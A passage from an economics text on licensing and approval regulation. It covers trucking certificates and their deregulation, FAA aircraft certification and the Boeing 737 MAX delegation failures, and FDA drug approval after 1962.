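V = R₁/(1 + r) + R₂/(1 + r)² + … + Rₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

where R is the monopoly profit expected in each year and r is the return on other investments of similar risk. If the profit is constant and lasts indefinitely, V = R/r. In an example from Kafoglis, a trucker invests $80,000 and would be content with a return of 10 percent, but regulated rates yield 12 percent. The extra $1,600 a year makes the certificate worth $16,000. With open entry, other truckers would undercut those rates until the extra profit and the value of the certificate disappeared.

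Trucking certificates were valuable. The ATA reported in 1974 that recent buyers had paid about 15 to 20 percent of the annual revenue the certificates produced. Kafoglis examined 43 sales of certificates without any other assets between 1967 and 1971. The sellers had paid $776,800 in total, held the certificates for ten years on average, and received $3,844,100, a gain of 13 percent a year after inflation. Associated Transport had valued its certificates at $976,000 in its accounts, and they sold for $20.6 million at auction in 1976.

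The ICC replied that it hardly limited the supply of licences, since it approved over 80 percent of applications. According to Kafoglis, people still paid so much for licences the government gave away because most approvals created no real competition. The ICC might license a carrier to serve one new factory, or extend an existing certificate where nobody objected. Lawyers probably advised many people against applying to compete directly with existing firms.

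Kamerschen and Paul (1978), in *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking*, thought that Kafoglis had claimed too much. His sample was small and included only certificates that had sold, whereas a substantial number of Associated Transport's had received no bids. They also argued that trucking was riskier than most industries, so investors needed higher returns. Some of their figures on risk came from rate bureaus' filings for higher rates.

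Their warning about the sample is fair, and the 13 percent figure may well be too high. Their point about risk is weaker, because although investors in trucking may need a high return, a return that only compensates them for risk leaves nothing to pay for a certificate. A better objection, which Kafoglis accepted, is that a certificate might be worth more to one carrier than another because it filled a gap in a route network. In that case, part of the price was a payment to escape the ICC's own detours and restrictions, which is a cost of regulation but not a measure of excessive rates.

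### The reforms of 1978 to 1980

The ICC began to open the industry before Congress did. Presidents Ford and Carter had appointed commissioners who favoured competition, and from 1978 the agency made entry much easier. The ATA and the Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought the changes, though the ATA was divided because some members wanted fewer restrictions on their own business. Large shippers such as Sears and DuPont supported reform, as did consumer groups and small truckers whom the ICC had kept out of regulated markets. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 confirmed most of the ICC's changes and limited others.

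| Question | Under the 1935 Act | Under the 1980 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need? | Yes, and that existing service is inadequate | Yes, but it only has to show a useful service that meets a public demand |
| Does the regulator limit the number of licences? | No fixed number, but refusals and narrow grants | No fixed number, and far fewer refusals |
| May rivals oppose an application? | Yes, and harm to them counts against it | Yes, if they serve or have sought the same traffic, but harm to them is not enough |
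| Does the regulator control prices or output? | Filed rates, mostly set through rate bureaus, and limits on goods and routes | Filed rates with some freedom to change them, and fewer limits on goods and routes |
| How heavy is the fixed cost for a small firm? | A long contested hearing, or the price of an existing certificate | A much easier application |
| Who makes the technical judgement? | The ICC, on evidence from the applicant and its rivals | The ICC, but opponents must prove that the service would be against the public interest |

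In fiscal 1976 the ICC received 6,746 applications and approved about 70 percent at least in part, but only 468 grants went to new firms. In the first year of the 1980 Act it received 29,311 applications, approved 95 percent and made 2,452 grants to new firms. The fourfold rise in applications supports the view that the old rules had deterred many applicants. *An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* (Rose, 1988) reports that the number of interstate carriers rose from 16,000 in 1975 to more than 33,000 in 1985. By 1990 it had passed 40,000.

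The 1980 Act still required an applicant to be "fit, willing and able", and established carriers soon made use of this requirement. The ATA sued, and in October 1981 a federal appeals court agreed that the ICC had issued broad certificates without properly checking fitness. Some applicants had too few trucks, or the wrong kind, for all the service the ICC had authorised. Breen objected that a carrier could buy trucks as its business grew. If it must own them before it applies, a failed application costs more, and a rule about competence starts to keep out small firms.

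The ICC's new chairman, Reese Taylor, also drafted a stricter fitness law. He pointed out that the agency still approved as large a share of applications as before. His predecessor, Marcus Alexis, replied that the certificates had become narrower. Moore told Congress that the restrictions were making certificates valuable again.

### What owners and drivers lost

The average price in samples of certificate sales fell from $500,000 in the mid-1970s to $15,000 in 1982. In July 1980 trucking firms carried certificates on their books at $785 million, and at the end of that year the accounting standards board told them to write off the whole amount. Breen argues that the recession then under way could not explain the collapse, because a recession lowers profits for a year or two, while the price of a certificate depends on profits over many years. The collapse is stronger evidence of rent than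 the earlier price rises, because this evidence doesn't depend on how one measures the normal return in trucking.

*The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose 1985) found similar evidence in share prices. Announcements about deregulation reduced the value of trucking firms by 8 to 19 percent, which implies that investors expected competition to reduce profits. Rose later estimated the total loss for the 32 carriers in the study at more than $872 million in 1986 dollars.

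Other studies reached different conclusions. *The Effects of Motor Carrier Deregulation*, which compared share prices before and after the 1980 Act, concluded that investors saw deregulation as a net benefit to carriers, especially large ones. Tang (1999), in *Impacts of Deregulation on the Performance of Trucking Firms*, reviews this research and helps explain the conflict. Rose and a later team both found that share prices fell in response to the ICC's actions before the Act, but not to the Act itself. By the summer of 1980 investors already knew that the ICC was opening the industry, and in some respects the Act stopped the ICC from going further. A comparison that starts in 1980 therefore misses most of the loss.

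Drivers had shared in the rent. Rose (1987), in *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation*, found that union drivers had earned 50 percent more than non-union drivers under regulation and less than 30 percent more afterwards. She estimated their loss at $950 million to $1.6 billion a year. Even if certificates had been worth four times their book value, the drivers' losses would have exceeded the certificates' total value within about three years. The recession may account for part of the fall in wages, but drivers had probably received a large share of what shippers overpaid. The price of a certificate measures only the owner's share, so it understates the total rent.

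### Ruinous competition, small towns and safety

Supporters of the 1935 Act argued that without entry control truckers would cut rates until nobody could make a living. According to Breen, such a collapse requires firms with high fixed costs and equipment they cannot sell or use elsewhere, as well as a long-term decline in demand. Trucking fits these conditions poorly, because a firm with too little work can lay off drivers, postpone buying trucks and use fewer subcontractors.

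Many carriers failed after 1980. The Teamsters counted 416 unionised firms that closed between August 1980 and June 1981, although Breen was not sure that the ICC had regulated all of them. New firms more than replaced the ones that closed. Profits fell, as expected when a rent disappears, but investors kept financing the industry.

Rose reports that revenue per ton-mile, after inflation, fell 14 percent between 1978 and 1984 for common carriers, which serve the general public. Her figures also show that it had been falling at about the same yearly pace since 1970, so this drop alone doesn't show that deregulation lowered rates. Contract carriers, which work for particular customers, give clearer evidence because their rates fell much faster after 1978 than before. Florida, which deregulated trucking within the state in 1980, also gives clearer evidence. Three economists found that rates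 at ten firms there fell 15 percent, after allowing for fuel prices and the type of shipment.

The fear of monopoly was partly right for one kind of trucking. Firms that combine small shipments need a network of terminals, and the eight largest raised their share of that business from 26 percent in 1977 to 49 percent in 1987. The eight largest carriers of full truckloads lost a little share. Tang found no sign in the 1990s that large firms were earning monopoly profits.

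An ICC survey covering the first six months of the 1980 Act found that service to small towns was mostly unchanged, despite predictions that they would lose it once carriers no longer earned enough on busy routes to pay for quiet ones. Where service had changed, more shippers reported an improvement than a decline. The ATA objected that the survey did not cover rates. In Florida, ICC staff found that many small-town rates had gone down, but the Florida economists found that rates fell more in large markets than in small ones. Across the country, rates for very small shipments rose faster than inflation in the first year.

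The evidence on safety is thinner. Rose found that accidents per mile continued to decline in the 1980s and that studies showed no significant difference between regulated and unregulated carriers. Early data suggested that new carriers had worse safety records than established ones, which would be a reason to inspect them more closely. Entry control had never provided much inspection. Before 1983 the federal government had only 100 inspectors for hundreds of thousands of trucks. In California, more intensive inspection was associated with fewer accidents caused by trucks.

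Responsibility for truck safety had already moved from the ICC to the new Department of Transportation in 1967, a separation like the one Congress had made earlier for airlines. In 1994 Congress ended most of the remaining rate filings and stopped the states from controlling truck routes and rates within their borders. The ICC closed at the end of 1995, and the Department of Transportation went on regulating truck safety.

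## Aircraft type certification by the FAA

An aircraft manufacturer in the United States must get the FAA's approval for each new design, but it does not have to show that airlines need another aircraft. The main worry about this system is that the FAA relies on manufacturers' own employees for much of the checking, not that certification keeps competitors out. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, the staff of a congressional committee concluded that the FAA had been too close to Boeing to do its job.

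### From application to airworthiness certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes seven phases:

1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the aircraft. It applies for a type certificate, which approves the design, and a production certificate, which approves the manufacturing.
2. The FAA sets the certification basis, meaning the list of rules the design must meet. It can add special conditions, grant exemptions or accept a different way of reaching the same level of safety.
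3. The manufacturer drafts certification plans. These state, for each regulation, which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show compliance. The FAA reviews them and agrees a schedule.
4. The manufacturer prepares its factory and quality system, and the FAA audits them.
5. The manufacturer supplies engineering data and safety assessments and carries out ground and flight tests. The FAA inspects prototypes, authorises official test flights and checks compliance.
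6. The FAA verifies that the design has met every requirement and issues the type certificate.
7. The FAA examines whether the manufacturer can build the same aircraft consistently, and issues the production certificate.

The textbook *Airworthiness* explains that flying a particular aircraft requires an airworthiness certificate, which is separate from the type certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer with a production certificate can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds "without further showing". Safety then depends heavily on the manufacturer's quality system.

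None of the seven phases includes a test of public need or a limit on the number of manufacturers. Another textbook chapter, *Type Certification*, notes that anyone may apply, including "dreamers who make sketches on kitchen tables", though applicants must show that the product meets the design standards.

| Question | Type certification |
|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need? | No, only that the design meets the safety rules |
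| Does the regulator limit the number of certificates? | No |
| May rivals oppose an application? | Not on the ground that they already serve the market |
| Does the regulator control prices or output? | Not normally, though the FAA capped 737 MAX production in 2024 after a manufacturing failure |
| How heavy is the fixed cost for a small firm? | Years of tests and documents, which weigh most on makers of small aircraft |
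| Who makes the technical judgement, and who pays them? | FAA engineers or, very often, the manufacturer's employees acting for the FAA |

Under the FAA's regulations, a new design must normally meet the rules in force on the date of application. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can sometimes keep older rules, and the FAA need not reassess the parts that the change doesn't affect. Boeing used this procedure, known as the Changed Product Rule, for the 737 MAX. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012, the year Boeing applied.

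### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate the testing and inspection behind a certificate, and matters related to issuing it, to a qualified private person. For decades the agency did this by appointing individual engineers as designees, many of whom worked for manufacturers. Under the later Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a unit within a company, and the company selects and manages the unit's staff. The FAA then supervises the organisation more than the individual engineers.

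Suppose a Boeing engineer writes a safety assessment for a new system. Another Boeing employee, a member of the ODA unit, checks it against the federal rules. If the FAA has delegated the finding of compliance, this employee's approval counts as the agency's own. Boeing pays both employees and loses money if the aircraft is late. An FAA engineer examines the assessment only if the agency has retained the finding or chooses to audit it.

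The FAA accepts this conflict of interest mainly because manufacturers have the specialists. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, some of them new engineers with little airworthiness experience. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the team thought that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

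Delegation was also a deliberate policy. The product certification guide that the FAA produced with the industry describes a transition to "progressively less direct involvement" of the agency in manufacturers' compliance work. A reasonable argument for this is that a regulator with few engineers should have them study new flight-control systems rather than repeat routine checks of door hinges. But this works only if the regulator finds out which systems are new and dangerous, and the FAA depended largely on the manufacturer for that information.

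Delegation also works only if the company's representatives can speak freely. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's procedures required representatives to try to resolve problems inside the ODA before involving the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA to understand an agreed method of compliance, but then had to submit a summary of the conversation to the ODA.

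### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous model, and Boeing placed them differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one. In both crashes a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

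Boeing's safety case depended on how quickly a pilot would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice the movement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance. Test pilots know which failure is coming, while airline pilots do not, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

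In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the test. The investigators found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA, although they acknowledged that the rules did not require Boeing to share the result.

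At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees also decided to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed-trim system because, according to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed with the plan.

Boeing then made MCAS more powerful. It had designed the system for unusual high-speed turns, but flight tests showed poor handling near a stall (when the wings begin to lose lift), so it extended MCAS to lower speeds. Two senior managers approved the redesign in March 2016. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

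FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 did know about the change, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021). Boeing also mentioned it in briefings to officials, but played down its importance. The certification plans and some of the safety documents still described the earlier version. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. Each group at the agency therefore had part of the information, and the engineers who might have recognised the danger had too little.

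Delegation made this worse. The FAA initially let Boeing's ODA accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans, and delegated more as the work went on. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS at first, but later delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Its members, who had the advantage of hindsight, reasoned that MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not foreseen, which should have prompted a formal review. They thought this review would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

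The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA did not concentrate on it, and better compliance with the existing rules would not have been enough to change that.

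The FAA began asking detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service. Its staff concluded in a report that the information Boeing had supplied was not enough for an independent reviewer to fully understand how the system worked. Managers were still reviewing the report when the second aircraft crashed.

### Reform and the return of Boeing's authority

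Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and it requires the FAA to approve the employees whom a company selects for its ODA. It also prohibits companies from interfering with those employees' work for the agency. Congress thus kept delegation but restored some of the FAA's earlier direct control over individual designees.

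It also required a panel of experts to review the ODAs of aircraft manufacturers. The panel made 53 recommendations in February 2024, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53.

Another failure occurred on January 5, 2024, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. Unlike MCAS, which was a design failure, this was a manufacturing failure, so it concerned the production certificate more than the type certificate. The FAA increased its inspections and capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month.

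The FAA limited Boeing's output because it doubted the company's quality control, and it could lift the limit when those doubts were resolved. In October 2025 it raised the limit to 42. The limit resembled entry licensing in restricting output, and it may well have helped Airbus, Boeing's main rival, but the FAA did not base it on how many aircraft the airlines needed.

The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. It had already renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, starting that June. Boeing therefore kept its wider delegated authority after both crashes and the door-panel failure, although the FAA watched it more closely.

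Reform of the certification rules themselves has been slower. The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation OIG made in 2021, but two remained open in June 2026. One of the two was to update the Changed Product Rule so that it deals properly with new technology in old designs. MCAS had exposed this weakness in the rule.

### Capture or a shortage of engineers

The House investigators called the FAA's weak oversight the result of "regulatory capture". If they were right, the capture was corrosive, since they accused Boeing of weakening safety oversight. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the House committee called the investigators' report partisan. But a Senate Commerce Committee investigation, begun under its Republican chairman Roger Wicker, also found that Boeing had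 inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times when the agency was recertifying the MAX.

Some of the most shocking evidence doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. Boeing played down MCAS because it expected the FAA to demand more work if it understood the system. A company that fully controlled its regulator would have had less reason to hide anything from it. The 2013 minutes show that Boeing intended to avoid scrutiny, but they also imply that it thought the FAA's engineers could still cause it problems.

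A shortage of staff and expertise explains much of what followed. A few dozen officials had to make their own findings and supervise 1,500 people at Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought this may have left too few specialists on the MAX, and noted that the FAA had very few experts in how people interact with machines. In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) use the FAA as a case study and expect a lack of in-house expertise to hamper federal oversight of AI as well. This fits McCarty's account of regulators that depend on firms for information.

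But a shortage of engineers cannot explain why managers overruled the engineers they had. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that several career officials had documented cases in which FAA specialists found a Boeing design potentially unsafe and not compliant with the rules, and their managers sided with Boeing. One case concerned lightning protection on the 787. The agency already had the expertise and information it needed. Managers may sometimes have had good technical reasons to disagree, so each case must be examined separately, but the pattern is much closer to capture than the confusion over MCAS was.

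The views of FAA staff are consistent with this. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 43 percent of respondents believed the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49 percent believed it would not address safety concerns. Many thought senior leaders cared too much about the industry's commercial goals. These are perceptions, and dissatisfied employees may have been more likely to respond. Still, if the agency's leaders sincerely regard a manufacturer's schedule as part of their own job, that would fit Kwak's idea of cultural capture. Gates reports that the Inspector General similarly found that a culture driven by certification schedules made it harder for engineers in the Boeing oversight office to do their work.

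One old explanation for such a culture is the FAA's original mandate to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. Critics argued that the agency could not do both well, and Congress removed the duty to promote the industry after a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996. The MAX received its certificate more than 20 years later, so the formal mandate cannot be the whole cause. Officials can still see the industry's success as their responsibility after the statute has changed, especially when the country has only one large airliner manufacturer.

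The long-run safety record is the best evidence against a sweeping charge of capture. In the 20 years before 2018, deaths per passenger on American commercial flights fell by 95 percent, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review finished its work in 2019, one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years. The FAA delegated work throughout this period, and these results would be hard to explain if manufacturers had made certification meaningless.

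However, the accident record does not show that the certification system was still sound in 2017. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect the record, and most aircraft in service at any time were certified years earlier. Oversight of new designs could therefore deteriorate for a long time before it affected the overall accident rate. The MAX, a new model, had its first fatal crash 17 months after entering service.

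The case for capture is partly proven by Carpenter and Moss's standard. There is documentary evidence that Boeing tried to reduce scrutiny, and fairly good evidence that some FAA managers gave way to Boeing against their own experts' advice. It is harder to show that this influence contributed more to the MCAS failure than inadequate staffing and a badly designed process did. The two explanations are also not fully separate, because an industry might lobby for a small regulator and wide delegation. Proving that this happened would require evidence about budgets and legislation, not just about the certification of one aircraft. If there was capture, it was probably weak as Carpenter and Moss define it, because certification still did far more good than harm. That is a reason to strengthen the FAA, which Congress chose to do.

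### Whether certification keeps manufacturers out

Certification is slow and expensive even for an established firm. Boeing applied for approval of the first MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017, although the aircraft was a revision of an existing model. Regulation's share of the cost is hard to estimate because a responsible manufacturer would do many of the same tests anyway.

The cost of certification probably does not decide whether a firm enters the airliner market. Developing a new airliner costs billions of dollars before the first sale. If a hypothetical newcomer expected to spend $10 billion, including $1 billion on certification, halving the cost of certification would reduce its total spending by only 5 percent. The firm would still need factories, suppliers, a worldwide repair network and airlines willing to buy from an unfamiliar manufacturer. Certification has also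 not shielded Boeing from competition. The House investigators attributed much of the pressure on the MAX programme to Airbus and its new A320neo.

The Changed Product Rule is a more plausible source of advantage for incumbents. Since 1982, newly certified aircraft have commonly had a system that shows pilots faults and helps them decide which to handle first. Boeing argued that installing it on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. A newcomer has no old certificate to base such a request on. Keeping the MAX similar to earlier 737s also helped Boeing avoid simulator training for pilots, a saving it could offer airlines that already flew the 737.

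An old type certificate therefore has some of the commercial value that trucking certificates had, although the FAA does not limit how many it issues. The same rule allowed a less modern design to remain in production. A stricter rule might improve both safety and competition here, but not in every case, because manufacturers might put off useful improvements if even small changes required full certification under the latest rules.

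Fixed costs matter much more for small aircraft. Suppose, again hypothetically, that certification costs $10 million. A company that expects to sell 2,000 aircraft must recover $5,000 on each, while one that expects to sell 200 must recover $50,000. Adding $50,000 to the price of a light aircraft may lose the sale, or the company may decide to keep building an old design instead.

The FAA acknowledged this problem when it rewrote its rules for small aeroplanes, those with up to 19 passenger seats. The new rules, which took effect in August 2017, replaced many detailed design requirements with broader performance standards. Manufacturers could now propose their own ways of meeting a standard, where previously they had to ask for an exemption if their technology differed from what the rule assumed. The FAA expected the change to reduce costs and bring safety equipment to market sooner. Its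 view that costs could fall without lowering the safety standard is good evidence that the old rules had burdened small manufacturers more than safety required. The rule change does not show that many new firms entered afterwards. Small manufacturers still had to pay for tests, and industry committees write many of the accepted methods for meeting the new standards, which favours companies that can spare engineers to attend.

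## Drug approval by the FDA

A drug company runs and pays for the trials of a new drug, and the FDA's own staff decide whether the results justify letting the company sell it. The FAA, by contrast, often lets a manufacturer's employees make safety findings on its behalf. Economists have mostly criticised the FDA's system for keeping useful drugs and small companies out of the market. Other critics worry that the FDA gives in too easily to the companies it regulates.

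### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send the FDA a new drug application with evidence that the drug was safe. The company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object in time, normally within sixty days. The FDA could not demand proof that the drug worked. Officials still considered effectiveness when they judged lifesaving drugs, because a literal test of safety would have ruled out insulin.

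Almost nobody supervised drug tests on people. As Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets of thalidomide, a sedative, and gave them to about 20,000 patients. The doctors did not legally have to tell these patients that the drug was experimental. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept thalidomide off the market because she thought the testing was inadequate. Even so, American women who had taken the tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities, and the drug did far more harm in Europe.

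The campaign for a stricter law had begun earlier, over economic concerns. In hearings that started in 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver's subcommittee heard that companies were patenting minor variants of existing drugs, exaggerating their merits to doctors and charging high prices. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide. On this account, the law came from a determined senator and a public scandal, which fits Wilson's entrepreneurial politics better than Stigler's theory of an industry acquiring its own regulation.

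The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also removed the deadline for the FDA's decision and gave the agency authority over trials in people and over advertising claims. The effectiveness requirement was partly meant to stop patients from wasting money, so the modern system has always had purposes besides safety.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

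The main steps, as Seidman and Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describe them, are these:

1. The company tests the substance in the laboratory and on animals.
2. It asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people, and submits its earlier results and a detailed plan.
3. In Phase I trials, it looks for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease.
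4. In Phase II and Phase III trials, it examines safety and effectiveness in patients.
5. It submits a new drug application with the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label.
6. The FDA decides whether to approve the drug.
7. After approval, the FDA monitors reports of harm. It can require more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

Carpenter regards compulsory experiments combined with a veto as the core of approval regulation. Most of the cost comes from the experiments, and the veto gives companies a reason to do them properly.

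The law requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations", but officials have to judge what is adequate. A statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the tests he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards. Officials must also weigh benefits against risks, because no drug powerful enough to be useful is perfectly safe. Even aspirin can cause stomach bleeding. An FDA lawyer said that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. Curing a fatal disease might justify harm that is unacceptable in a sleeping pill.

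The FDA makes this judgement for all patients at once, but a drug that is too dangerous for most of them may still be the best choice for a few. The pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna therefore wanted individual doctors to make more of these decisions. Supporters of the 1962 law replied that doctors prescribed badly and would misuse dangerous drugs, but that is an argument for regulating doctors rather than drugs.

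Drug applications grew much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

### New drugs before and after 1962

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a single chemical formula that nobody has sold before, so the count excludes new brands and combinations of old ingredients.

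Peltzman tried to work out how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 law. He assumed that they wanted a certain number of formulas on the market, N*, which depended on the demand for drugs. If N was the number they already had, they would introduce

n = k(N* − N)

new drugs in a year, where k is the share of the gap that they close. He estimated demand from earlier prescription sales and spending on doctors, and fitted the equation to data for 1948 to 1962. The result for k was about two-thirds, so companies that wanted 30 more formulas would introduce about 20 of them within a year.

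The equation tracked changes in the number of new drugs before 1962 fairly well, including a fall from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

Fewer new drugs could still be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors, demand for a new drug would fall as they learned the truth. He found little difference between demand soon after a drug's introduction and demand four years later, and concluded that the law had little waste to prevent. He estimated that it saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition.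 He compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

These findings got a hostile reception at Senate hearings in 1973. Senator Gaylord Nelson objected that sales do not measure medical value, because doctors may keep prescribing a drug that experts think should rarely be used. This is a serious problem for Peltzman's test, which depends on doctors learning from their mistakes. Peltzman also had some evidence that didn't depend on sales. Judgements by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association's drug council suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs had been ineffective, both before and after 1962.

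The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. Peltzman answered that the agency's criteria were subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant fall. FDA witnesses refused to put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. They measured neither the benefits nor the risks of regulation, but told the senators that the benefits far outweighed the risks.

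A more damaging criticism concerns the 25 missing drugs. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, point out that Peltzman's equation included changes in demand but not changes in the difficulty of finding new drugs. Any other cause of the decline would therefore appear in his results as an effect of the law. There were several candidates:

- Companies might have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s.
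- Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought this would have reduced the number of adventurous drugs even if the whole FDA staff "had gone fishing".
- Better science had made safety testing more elaborate, and companies might have adopted the new tests anyway to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the American law from these other causes. British companies faced the same scientific problems, and thalidomide had affected Britain directly. Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. They counted the new chemical entities that each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of earlier research spending.

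| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| Fall in productivity | About sixfold | Nearly threefold |

The fall in British productivity suggests that much of the American decline would have happened without the 1962 law, but American productivity fell about twice as far. After a fuller statistical analysis, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3.

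Britain is an imperfect comparison, and the researchers had only two years of British data from before 1962. But some of the problems make their estimate of the law's effect too low. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the American law probably reduced their productivity too, and Britain's own safety reviews may have reduced it further. Peltzman was probably right that the law had a large effect, but wrong to blame it for the entire decline.

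None of these calculations settles whether the law was worth having. Peltzman did try to include safety in his larger study, and he concluded that the amendments had so far brought no significant safety benefit. The size of that benefit depends on how many disasters like thalidomide the amendments prevented, which nobody knows.

### Small firms and large firms

By one estimate, the cost of developing a new chemical entity rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972. The share of drugs entering clinical trials that reached the market fell from about one in three in the 1950s to fewer than one in ten by the 1970s.

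The lower success rate raises the cost of each successful drug even if each trial costs the same. Suppose testing a drug costs $1 million. If one in three succeeds, a company must earn $3 million from each successful drug to recover its testing costs. If one in ten succeeds, it must earn $10 million. A large company can spread the risk over many drugs, while a small one may run out of money before its first success. Drugs for rare diseases may never earn enough to cover these costs, whatever the size of the company.

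Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared companies by research spending, again using British trends to allow for causes other than the FDA. He found that regulation caused "devastating reductions" in the research productivity of smaller American companies. The largest companies apparently gained on balance, because their sales increased.

This is much better evidence than a count of companies that left the industry. It also fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, and Thomas had earlier co-written "Predation through Regulation". But his results on drugs concern the law's effects, and don't show that the companies that benefited had wanted it.

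Large companies also seem to have got quicker decisions. Mary Olson's 1997 study, which Carpenter (2004) summarises in *Protection without Capture*, covered drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 1992. Companies with more employees, more research spending and more previous applications had shorter approval times, even after she allowed for clinical differences between the drugs and the priority the FDA had given them. The General Accounting Office also found in 1995 that companies with more submissions received faster reviews.

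Olson thought FDA officials treated a company's experience and research spending as signs of a good product. She did not conclude that large companies had captured the agency. A reviewer who cannot observe everything about a drug may reasonably consider who made it, just as a bank considers a borrower's history. The practice could still be unfair to a new company with an equally good drug.

### How a neutral regulator can favour established firms

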